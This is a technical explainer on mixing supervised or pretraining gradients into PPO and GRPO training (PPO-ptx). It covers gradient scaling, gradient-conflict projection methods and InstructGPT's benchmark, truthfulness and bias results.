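Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, point out that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group of responses, so any part of $\nabla \log \pi$ that all the responses share cancels out. In SFT the weight is always positive, so the shared part adds up. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model separately with each method, the weight changes had an average size of 7.4 with SFT and about 0.03 with GRPO. The two methods may have used different step sizes, so these figures do not give the relative size of the gradients in a mixed run, but they are a reason to measure the gradients before choosing $\gamma$. PPO's advantages come from a critic, and they sum to zero only if the program subtracts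 their average across the batch.

### One update, step by step

In simplified pseudocode, one round of training looks like this:

```
responses  = policy.generate(prompts)
scores     = reward_model(prompts, responses)
rewards    = KL penalty at every token, plus the score at the last
advantages = GAE(rewards, critic predictions)

for each minibatch of responses:
    clear the policy's gradient buffer

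    ppo_loss = -mean(min(ratio * A, clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * A))
    add the gradient of ppo_loss to the buffer

    text     = next minibatch of fixed text
    sup_loss = -mean(log-probability of each token in text)
    add gamma * (gradient of sup_loss) to the buffer

    if the buffer's norm exceeds the limit, scale it down
    take one optimiser step on the policy
    update the critic on its own loss
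```

Ouyang and colleagues computed the two gradients one after the other and accumulated both before each step. This is equivalent to one step on the combined objective, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. It also doesn't require holding both minibatches in memory at once.

The supervised part adds one forward and one backward pass through the policy but no text generation, which is usually the slow part of PPO training. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open-source training library, reports that generation took about 80% of the time in a PPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

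The last steps of the loop act on the sum of the two gradients, so each gradient affects how the other is applied. Suppose the PPO gradient has a norm of 1, the scaled supervised gradient has a norm of 3, and the two are perpendicular. Their sum has a norm of about 3.16. If the program limits the norm to 1, it divides the sum by 3.16, which reduces the PPO part to a norm of about 0.32, whereas the PPO gradient alone would have kept its norm of 1.

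With Adam, the optimiser Ouyang and colleagues used, $\gamma$ mainly controls the direction of the step, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Multiplying both gradients by 10 therefore changes almost nothing, while multiplying only the supervised gradient by 10 turns the step towards better text prediction without making it anywhere near 10 times as long.

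### PPO's ratio clipping leaves the supervised part alone

Lv and colleagues express PPO's ratio clipping as a mask that multiplies each sampled token's gradient by 0 or 1. The supervised gradient has no such mask because the fixed text did not come from the old policy and there is no ratio to clip, so every token contributes at every step.

The supervised gradient can also set the PPO gradient to zero for some tokens. Suppose a sampled token has a positive advantage, and a supervised step raises its ratio from 1.1 to 1.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the token's PPO gradient is then zero, but later supervised steps in the same round can still raise its probability. The only direct limits on the supervised part are $\gamma$, the learning rate and the cap on the gradient's norm.

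### Why coefficients from different papers are not comparable

InstructGPT used a coefficient of 27.8, while *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a method for training text classifiers, set both of its loss weights to 1. The same coefficient can have very different effects in two programs, so the larger number does not mean that InstructGPT relied more heavily on its supervised gradient.

One reason is that programs combine token losses differently. Lv and colleagues write the reinforcement-learning loss as a sum over the tokens of a response and the supervised loss as an average over the tokens of a demonstration. Zeng and colleagues do the opposite. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a coefficient of 1, a supervised token has a thousandth of the weight of a sampled token with an advantage of 1 under the first convention, and a thousand times its weight under the second. The balance between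 the two gradients therefore differs by a factor of a million. The difference was smaller in practice because the supervised part of *GTA* is only a short guess at the label.

Advantages also have no fixed scale. If their standard deviation is 0.1, dividing them by it makes the PPO gradient 10 times larger. A supervised coefficient of 27.8 then has the same relative strength as 2.78 had before. Without this normalisation, switching to a reward model with a wider range of scores changes the balance between the PPO and supervised gradients.

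Hu and colleagues recommend tuning the pretraining loss relative to the scale of the policy loss, which can mislead if taken literally. Once a program has shifted the advantages to average zero, the PPO loss on a fresh batch is about zero because every ratio is 1, but its gradient can still be large. A better measure is the norm of the scaled supervised gradient divided by the norm of the PPO gradient, which already reflects all of these conventions.

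### The coefficient sets strength and the data ratio sets noise

The *data ratio* is the number of supervised examples per reinforcement-learning episode. Ouyang and colleagues used eight. If the program averages the supervised gradient over examples, a higher ratio makes the gradient estimate less noisy but does not change its average strength.

Take one direction in weight space. Let the true supervised gradient along it be $\mu$, and let single examples vary around this value with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m$ examples in a minibatch, the supervised part of the update has

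$$\text{mean } \gamma\mu, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\gamma\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

If $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 8$ and $\gamma = 1$, a minibatch of 64 examples gives an average push of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. With 512 examples, the average stays at 1 but the standard deviation falls to 0.35. Doubling $\gamma$ instead doubles both the push and the noise. A large coefficient therefore works best with plenty of supervised data. Extra text doesn't reduce the noise in the PPO gradient, however, so the benefit is limited.

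If the program sums over examples, or adds up the gradients of several supervised minibatches without dividing by their number, a higher data ratio strengthens the supervised gradient. Someone who copies a coefficient needs to know whether the original program summed or averaged.

### How it differs from the KL penalty

The supervised term and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to what it has already learned. The KL penalty is computed only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts and keeps the policy close to the reference model, while the supervised term makes a fixed set of text more likely under the policy.

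The supervised term and the KL penalty act differently from the first step. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, which is the SFT model, so the gradient of the KL penalty starts at zero. The supervised gradient usually does not, because SFT has already made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The supervised term can therefore restore abilities that the model lost during SFT, while the KL penalty is lowest when the policy matches the SFT model.

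The two terms also correspond to opposite directions of KL divergence. For the supervised term,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_\theta) - H(D),$$

where $H(D)$ is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the policy. Raising the log-probability of the text is thus the same as lowering $\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the policy in first place.

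Suppose that both the text and the reference model use two continuations equally often, and that reinforcement learning makes the policy favour one of them:

| Policy's probabilities | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(text ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

As the policy abandons a behavior, the KL penalty's divergence levels off at the 0.69 calculated earlier, while the supervised term's divergence grows without limit. A supervised gradient is therefore much better at stopping the policy from abandoning behaviors, as long as they appear in the supervised text.

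The supervised term cannot replace the KL penalty. Pretraining text rarely resembles a chat response, so training on it does little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes on the training prompts. Lv and colleagues include both divergences in their extended objective, and PPO-ptx also uses both.

### A toy example

This toy example replaces a model's billions of weights with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. The reward is $-\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$, so it reaches its maximum of 0 whenever $a + b = 1$. An old ability depends only on $b$, and its loss is $\tfrac12 b^2$.

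The reward has the same slope in $a$ and $b$, so training on reward alone raises both equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The reward there is perfect, but the ability has dropped unnecessarily, since (1, 0) gives the same reward.

Now add the ability loss with weight $\gamma$. At the best point both slopes are zero:

$$-(a+b-1) = 0, \qquad -(a+b-1) - \gamma b = 0.$$

The first equation gives $a + b = 1$, and the second then gives $b = 0$. This holds for any positive $\gamma$.

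A penalty on distance from the start, $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.5\,(a^2 + b^2)$, stands in for the KL penalty. It pulls equally on both numbers because it contains no information about which of them the ability depends on.

| Objective | End point $(a, b)$ | Reward | Ability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Reward and any supervised weight above 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and distance penalty | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.02 | 0.08 |

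With the distance penalty, the model gets less reward and still loses some of the ability. A real KL penalty measures changes in outputs, not weights, but it has the same weakness when the training prompts don't show which changes damage other abilities.

The size of $\gamma$ still affects how long training takes. With a small $\gamma$, the numbers first move close to (0.5, 0.5) and then drift slowly towards (1, 0). The drift takes about eight times as long at $\gamma = 0.1$ as at $\gamma = 1$, and a run that stops early leaves the ability damaged.

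The example assumes there is another way to earn the reward. Suppose instead that the reward and the ability loss both depend only on $b$, with the reward equal to $-\tfrac12(b-1)^2$ and the ability loss still $\tfrac12 b^2$. The best point is then $b = 1/(1+\gamma)$.

| $\gamma$ | $b$ | Reward | Ability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
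| 3 | 0.25 | −0.28 | 0.03 |

No setting avoids the trade-off, and the distance penalty has exactly the same effect here as a supervised term with $\gamma = 0.5$. Mixing in a supervised gradient works better than a general pull towards the starting point only if the model has some freedom in how it earns reward. Large models should often have this freedom because they have so many weights, but some goals conflict directly, such as refusing a request and answering it.

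### When the two gradients conflict

Let $g_R$ be the direction that raises reward fastest and $g_S$ the direction that most improves prediction of the text. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$c = \frac{g_R \cdot g_S}{\|g_R\|\,\|g_S\|}.$$

If $c$ is positive, each gradient helps the other goal. If it is negative, a small step along $g_R + \gamma g_S$ can still improve both, provided that

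$$|c|\,\frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_S\|} \;<\; \gamma \;<\; \frac{1}{|c|}\,\frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_S\|}.$$

For gradients of equal length and a cosine of −0.5, any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2 works. At a cosine of −0.9 the range narrows to 0.9–1.11, and at −1 no $\gamma$ works.

Two goals can be compatible even when the cosine between their gradients is negative. At the point (0.3, 0.3) in the first toy example, the gradients are 135 degrees apart, but updating with their sum still leads to the point where both goals are fully met.

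Lv and colleagues conclude from the shared formula that SFT and reinforcement learning can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict". The formula alone does not establish this, since any two goals can be combined in a weighted sum, including the incompatible ones in the second toy example. Determining whether SFT and reinforcement learning conflict requires measuring the angle between their gradients.

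Such measurements are hard to interpret, because almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With a billion weights, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.00003. *GRRR* (2026) makes this point and compares its results with those for random updates. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, its weight changes were nearly perpendicular to those from SFT, or pointed very slightly against them. When the two methods trained separate copies of a base model, the changes were substantially more aligned.

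*Decouple before Integration* (2026) measured SFT and GRPO gradients during joint training and found that their conflict ratio stayed close to 0.5. The paper treats this as evidence of persistent conflict, but a ratio of 0.5 does not by itself show that the goals are opposed, because two unrelated gradients would also disagree in sign about half the time. Neither paper measured the angle between a PPO gradient and a gradient on pretraining text, which is the angle that matters for PPO-ptx.

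Several methods change one of the gradients when the cosine is negative. In *GTA*, Zeng and colleagues drop the supervised loss for that step. Yao and colleagues remove only the part of the supervised gradient that opposes the reward:

$$g_S' = g_S - \frac{g_S \cdot g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\, g_R$$

The remainder is perpendicular to $g_R$, so to a first approximation it has no effect on the reward. At (0.3, 0.3) in the toy example, $g_R = (0.4, 0.4)$ and $g_S = (0, -0.3)$. The projected supervised gradient is (0.15, −0.15), which raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by equal amounts. One can also project the other way, removing from $g_R$ whatever harms the ability. Applied to the two toy examples with small steps, the rules lead to different places:

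| Rule when the gradients conflict | Two numbers: end point $(a, b)$ | One shared number, $\gamma = 1$: $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add them anyway | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Drop the supervised gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Project the supervised gradient | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Project the reward gradient | (1, 0) | about 0 |

Dropping the supervised gradient does not protect the ability, because the two gradients conflict all the way to (0.5, 0.5). This matters less in *GTA*, where the supervised loss teaches the same task as the reward. Projection works well when the model can meet both goals. When it can't, projecting the supervised gradient fails to preserve the ability, while projecting the reward gradient stops the model from learning.

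Yao and colleagues tested projection on agents that learned to operate seven groups of phone apps in sequence. They combined GRPO with an SFT loss on tasks where none of the agent's attempts had earned full reward. For a 3-billion-parameter model, projection cut the average drop on earlier groups from 0.33 to 0.05 percentage points and raised the share of correct steps from 81.9% to 82.1%. Both effects are small enough that differences between runs could account for much of them. Changing the fixed supervised weight also made little difference, with accuracy at 81.6% for a weight of 1 and 81.9% for a weight of 0.01.

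Their choice of which gradient to project would be wrong for PPO-ptx. In their setting, the SFT loss teaches new tasks, and they treat the GRPO gradient as the one that protects old skills. In PPO-ptx, the supervised gradient protects old skills, so a developer who wants to guarantee that protection should project the PPO gradient instead.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* computes gradients on a few small datasets that represent general abilities, then removes from each alignment gradient the component that lies in the space those gradients span. This removes helpful components as well as harmful ones, so to a first approximation the update neither damages nor improves those abilities. The paper criticises both PPO-ptx and KL penalties as "soft constraints" because they counteract harmful parts of the update without removing them. Its experiments used SFT and DPO, not PPO.

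Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied a related idea to reinforcement learning. A layer with weights $W$ turns inputs $K$ into outputs $WK$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then $(W + \Delta)K = WK$, so the layer's outputs for those inputs don't change. They recorded the inputs to each layer on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, then restricted GRPO's updates to directions in which these inputs have almost no component.

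Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with projection to refuse harmful requests cut the success rate of such requests on the HarmBench test from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on school mathematics went from 81.7% to 82.0%. GRPO without a KL penalty also made the model safer but clearly weakened its general abilities. GRPO with the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. Projection lowered Llama 3 8B's win rate on an instruction-following test from 96.2% to 93.2%. On the Qwen model, projection took 102 seconds per step, compared with 94 for GRPO without the penalty and 129 with it.

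These guarantees hold only approximately in practice. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so even if the gradient is perpendicular to the protected directions, the final step may not be unless the program also projects that step. Niu and colleagues also had to treat small but nonzero overlaps as zero to leave the model any directions in which to learn. When they increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general abilities but became less safe, because it had fewer directions left to learn in.

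## What InstructGPT's pretraining mix recovered and what it cost

Ouyang and colleagues began mixing pretraining gradients into PPO because their first RLHF models had got worse at reading comprehension. They named the method PPO-ptx in their 2022 InstructGPT paper, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) uses the same name and formula. The InstructGPT paper is still one of the most detailed public tests of the method, with separate experiments on the coefficient, the amount of text, the length of training and the learning rate.

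### The training runs

The researchers trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each with and without the mix. Each run had 256,000 episodes in minibatches of 64, or 4,000 policy updates. PPO-ptx runs also used eight random examples from GPT-3's pretraining data per episode, so each update combined 64 responses with 512 pretraining examples. A whole run used about 2 million pretraining examples. The mixing coefficient $\gamma$ was 27.8 and the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.02 at every model size.

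OpenAI's 2022 announcement post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, called the pretraining mix "a small fraction of the original data". It was small compared with GPT-3's training data, but not compared with the reinforcement-learning data.

The PPO policies started from models trained on demonstrations for two epochs (passes through the data) with 10% pretraining data mixed in, rather than from the paper's baseline SFT models, which were trained for 16 epochs. Even the PPO runs without the pretraining mix therefore started from models that had recently been trained on some pretraining text. The researchers also tried starting from models trained for one epoch, and with 0% or 50% pretraining data. Labellers preferred the results from 10%, although the choice did not seem to matter much.

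### Scores with and without the mix

These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples:

| Benchmark | Task and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | questions about a passage, some unanswerable (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | questions that require reasoning over a passage, such as comparing numbers (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
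| QuAC | a series of questions about a passage (F1) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| WMT 2015 | French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the most plausible continuation (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

The model trained with PPO alone scored below GPT-3 on all five benchmarks. Adding the pretraining mix recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and QuAC, and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation.

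PPO-ptx did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, possibly because of how the benchmark is scored. The test program compares the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each continuation, instead of having the model write an answer. This measure is very close to what the supervised gradient trains. Two million more pretraining examples might have improved GPT-3's score without any reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't test that.

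Some benchmark scores rose or held steady under PPO. On RTE, which tests whether a passage supports a conclusion, few-shot accuracy rose from 0.614 for GPT-3 to 0.711 with PPO and 0.765 with PPO-ptx. RTE has only 277 questions, so small differences mean little. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive hardly changed.

Some of the losses were already present after SFT. The SFT baseline scored lower than the PPO model on HellaSwag, so there is no sign that reinforcement learning caused that loss. SFT accounts for 4.9 of the 13.4 points PPO lost relative to GPT-3 on translation, and for 3.9 of the 17.8 points it lost on SQuADv2. On DROP and QuAC, the SFT baseline beat GPT-3, so the losses appeared only with PPO.

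These splits are rough because the SFT column describes the 16-epoch models. The models used to start reinforcement learning were trained on the demonstrations for fewer epochs and also trained on pretraining text, so their performance had probably declined less. In that case, reinforcement learning caused more of the decline than the table suggests.

### What solved examples could not bring back

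The paper also tested every model without solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot). Comparing the two settings helps to separate lost abilities from changed habits:

| 175-billion-parameter models | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
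| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

On DROP, the SFT model's zero-shot score was far below GPT-3's, but examples in the prompt closed the gap. The model could still do the task, and had probably just stopped giving the short answers that score well on F1. The pretraining mix barely changed the zero-shot score, but it helped reduce the drop in score that PPO still showed when the prompt contained examples.

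On translation, however, fifteen solved examples in the prompt raised the PPO model's score by only 2.4 points, while the pretraining mix raised it by about 10, both with and without the examples. This looks more like a weakened ability than a changed habit, although a habit that examples barely change, such as paraphrasing freely instead of translating closely, could produce the same scores.

### The coefficient and the KL penalty

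To choose $\gamma$, the researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with a range of values and measured their SQuADv2 and DROP scores and their reward on held-out prompts. Values of 20 or more recovered the losses on both benchmarks. The reward fell as $\gamma$ rose, but only slightly at the chosen value of 27.8, and labellers' ratings hardly depended on $\gamma$. The coefficient affected the benchmarks to different degrees, but 27.8 seemed to work well at all three model sizes.

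Since SQuADv2 and DROP guided this choice, the good results on them slightly overstate the mix's benefit. Translation and HellaSwag are a fairer test of its effect on abilities that nobody tuned it for.

The researchers then set $\gamma$ to zero and tried to get the same protection by raising the KL coefficient. They went as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. Neither benchmark fully recovered, and the reward fell substantially.

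The stronger KL penalty probably fell short because it covers only the training prompts. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and only 2.6% of the prompts that labellers sorted by use asked for answers based on a given text. The choice of reference model is a less likely explanation. A penalty based on the SFT model, the usual reference, could only preserve whatever SFT had left, but these runs used GPT-3 itself as the reference, and the researchers got similar results with the SFT model. However, the comparison used a single small model, and later developers have not all had the same experience with the KL penalty.

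The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining mix. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with the mix at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, and the best results came at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### More text, longer runs and higher learning rates

The researchers also varied the data ratio while keeping $\gamma$ fixed:

| Pretraining examples per episode | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | prediction of pretraining text often got worse throughout the run |
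| 8 | training took twice as long as without the mix |
| 32 | better labeller ratings in preliminary tests, but training took several times longer than at 8 |

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the benefit of more text to better gradient estimates. If the program averaged over examples, going from 4 to 8 per episode would cut the noise in the supervised gradient by about 30%, and going from 8 to 32 would halve the remaining noise. They chose 8 as a compromise, so the published results probably understate what the method can do with a larger budget.

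Doubling the training time added little to the total computation because reinforcement learning was a small part of it. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at $10^{15}$ operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

Longer training brought the performance losses back. The researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO-ptx for 512,000 episodes, twice the normal length, using three random seeds. The model started with better scores than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and DROP but gradually fell slightly below it on both. At this coefficient, the pretraining mix slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so a coefficient that works for one run length may be too small for a longer one. However, in their other tests on this model, the researchers found no benefit from training past 256,000 episodes.

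The mix also made training more stable. At 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, every run without it diverged at learning rates above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$. Runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate. The paper doesn't explain why, but one reason may be that Adam keeps its step size about the same, so a large supervised gradient leaves less of each step to PPO. A high learning rate would then move the policy less in the direction of noisy advantage estimates.

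After testing the learning rates, the researchers kept the checkpoints that labellers rated highest. The final models with the mix (PPO-ptx) and without it (PPO) may therefore have used different learning rates, which could explain some of the difference in their scores.

### The cost in truthfulness

Mixing in pretraining data barely changed labellers' preferences. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse than PPO at the larger sizes. Labellers still preferred the largest PPO-ptx model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

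Scores on TruthfulQA changed much more. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced this benchmark, which has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. A stricter score also requires the answer to be informative.

Ouyang and colleagues used three prompts. The first gave six sample questions with answers. The second was an instruction to avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The third combined the first two.

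| Model size and prompt | True: GPT-3 | True: PPO | True: PPO-ptx | True and informative: PPO | True and informative: PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, samples | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 | 0.524 | 0.285 |
| 175 billion, samples | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| 175 billion, instruction | 0.570 | 0.879 | 0.815 | 0.382 | 0.494 |
| 175 billion, both | 0.438 | 0.944 | 0.610 | 0.588 | 0.315 |

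For the small model, the pretraining mix erased PPO's entire gain in truthfulness with the sample-question prompt. The large model kept most of its gain with that prompt, but its score with the combined prompt fell by about 33 percentage points.

With the instruction alone, the large model seems only to have become more willing to answer, since fewer of its answers were true but more were both true and informative. Greater willingness to answer does not explain the fall in true answers with the combined prompt, where true and informative answers fell by 27 percentage points and true but uninformative ones fell by only 6.

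The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because language models graded the answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained the original automatic judge largely on answers from older models, and found that it tended to mark long or carefully qualified answers as false. Ouyang and colleagues thank Lin and Evans for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated their PPO models' gains. If the judge graded the models without the mix more leniently, the mix did less harm than the table suggests.

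Human graders confirmed the result for the smallest model, finding the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The other PPO models showed small but significant improvements.

OpenAI writes in its post that the mix "roughly maintains performance on safety and human preferences". This is fair for labellers' preferences but hard to reconcile with the TruthfulQA scores. The post's chart shows scores of 0.413 for InstructGPT and 0.224 for GPT-3, combined across model sizes. OpenAI left PPO without the mix out of the chart, which hides the drop in TruthfulQA score from adding the mix. Combining the sizes also hides the poor result for the smallest model.

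### Does the mix restore habits of web text?

Pretraining text contains French, but it also contains misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high likelihood under the model's training data. They asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Overall, the smallest model answered 37% of their questions truthfully and the largest only 20%, as one would expect if models that predict web text better also predict its mistakes better.

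A supervised gradient on the same text rewards those predictions again. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may make undesirable behaviours more likely if the pretraining data contains them. The fall in truthfulness fits this explanation, as do some of the paper's other measurements.

The clearest are on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Each presents pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as "he" or "she". The score is the entropy of the model's choice, which is 1 if it finds both sentences equally likely and falls towards 0 as it favours one of them. With no instruction in the prompt, the results were these:

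| Test and model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender, 1.3 billion | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.760 |
| Winogender, 6 billion | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.719 |
| Winogender, 175 billion | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 1.3 billion | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 6 billion | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.434 |
| CrowS-Pairs, 175 billion | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

PPO made the models more certain in their choices, and the pretraining mix returned their certainty almost exactly to GPT-3's level. This was an improvement on this measure, where higher entropy counts as less bias. The pretraining gradient makes the model predict text like GPT-3 again, whether or not the result is desirable.

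Toxicity changed in the same way, though by much less. When the 6-billion-parameter models continued passages without any instruction, the average toxicity score was 0.229 for GPT-3, 0.214 for PPO and 0.227 for PPO-ptx.

The pattern disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to be polite and unbiased. On CrowS-Pairs, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 0.243, even further from GPT-3's 0.362 than the PPO model's 0.270. This makes sense if the supervised gradient mostly controls how the model continues ordinary text, while the reward controls how it responds to instructions. But TruthfulQA does not fit this division neatly, because the large model lost the most with a prompt that included an instruction.

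Another possibility is that the mix weakened the effect of reinforcement learning, so that the models kept less of everything PPO had taught them. In that case, labellers should have liked their responses noticeably less, and they didn't. However, labellers mostly judged responses to requests such as writing and brainstorming, which seldom test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A general weakening that affected truthfulness more than style would be hard to detect from their judgments.

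The most direct test would be to repeat the run with the same coefficient and cleaner pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions, but they tried neither. A toxicity filter would not help much with TruthfulQA, since a false claim, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, can contain no toxic language.

### How far the results carry over

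GPT-3 dates from 2020. The experiments on $\gamma$, the KL penalty and longer training all used the smallest model. The benchmarks mostly involve short answers or multiple choice, and they include no tests of programming, mathematics or long conversations. Ouyang and colleagues show the largest PPO-ptx model explaining code and writing a story in French, but they picked those prompts to illustrate its abilities and did not measure them.

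Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that small models got much worse on many tests after RLHF, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tasks and stayed level on few-shot ones. Larger InstructGPT models had no such advantage. Without the pretraining mix, the largest lost 17.8 points on few-shot SQuADv2, compared with 10.8 for the smallest. The size of the alignment tax evidently depends on the data and the training recipe, so a developer should measure it before adopting a remedy.

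Newer models can still lose abilities, though not necessarily the same ones. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a full set of human preferences about helpfulness, and its average on five general benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 71.5. The largest drops were in following precise instructions, from 80.6 to 70.7, and in school mathematics, from 84.9 to 76.3. Such a model learns much of its instruction following after pretraining, so ordinary web text might do little to protect that ability.

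## Choosing the supervised data and its weight

Developers have also mixed other kinds of supervised text into reinforcement learning. The choice matters because a supervised loss protects only what its data contains. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a toy model that blends an old ability, with output distribution $p_o$, and a new one, with distribution $p_n$:

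$$q_w = w\,p_o + (1-w)\,p_n$$

If the training text shows only the new ability, the supervised loss is lowest at $w = 0$, so the model loses the old ability completely, even though it started with a perfect copy. If a tenth of the text shows the old ability, the loss is lowest at $w = 0.1$, because the model's outputs then match the text exactly. With a real language model, the prompt usually indicates which ability is needed, so the two compete less directly. But the loss still doesn't reward keeping an ability that the text never shows.

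There are four main sources of supervised text:

| Source | What it protects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | broad knowledge, languages, prediction of ordinary text | restores bad habits of web text and covers few skills learned later |
| SFT demonstrations | instruction following, output formats, the assistant's identity | pulls responses back towards the style that PPO is trying to improve |
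| A small curated set | whatever the developers put in it | memorisation, and gaps that nobody thought of |
| The policy's own correct responses | success on the training tasks | contains nothing that the policy has stopped doing |

InstructGPT's coefficient of 27.8 was tuned on pretraining text, so it does not indicate the right weight for the other three.

### Demonstrations for details that the reward model misses

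*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu et al., 2024) describes using PPO to align the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. After SFT, the model gave its name as ChatGLM when asked who it was. After RLHF, it called itself "an AI assistant" instead, and it sometimes wrote invalid JSON.

Hou and colleagues suggest two causes: the RLHF data differed from the SFT data, and the reward model could not judge such fine details. The reward model for their 32-billion-parameter policy matched human choices on only 65% of a test set. It would probably not detect one missing bracket in a long response.

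Their remedy was to add a next-token loss on a small set of prompts and human-annotated responses for particular tasks:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \gamma \sum_{(x,y) \in D_S} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $D_S$ is the set of demonstrations and $\gamma$ is the mixing coefficient. The method also keeps the KL penalty. The paper's training details omit both $\gamma$ and the number of demonstrations, so nobody can copy the setting directly.

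The paper lists this loss among its practical lessons but does not test it in its ablation study, which covers response length and a change to the reward. Human raters compared the 32-billion-parameter PPO model with its SFT version on 400 Chinese prompts. The PPO model won 30% of the comparisons, lost 15%, and tied the rest. On extracting information from text, which often requires valid JSON, it won 30% and lost 20%. The model apparently kept this skill through PPO training, but the comparison does not establish whether the supervised loss was the reason.

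Demonstrations suit this job well because the right answer is known exactly. The assistant has one name, and a program can check whether JSON is valid. Demonstrations suit open-ended requests less well. If the SFT model writes dull essays and PPO teaches it to write livelier ones, a supervised loss on the old essays pushes the model back towards dull writing at every step.

Demonstrations can themselves cause forgetting, as the earlier comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning showed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found the same pattern on general benchmarks that do not test reasoning. The amount of forgetting seems to depend on where the demonstrations come from. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting was as good as with reinforcement learning.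 Demonstrations from a closely related model may therefore be safer than ones from people or an unrelated model.

### A small curated set

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model with about a trillion parameters. During reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, the developers added a "PTX loss". The name resembles PPO-ptx, but they used high-quality samples selected by hand instead of random pretraining text.

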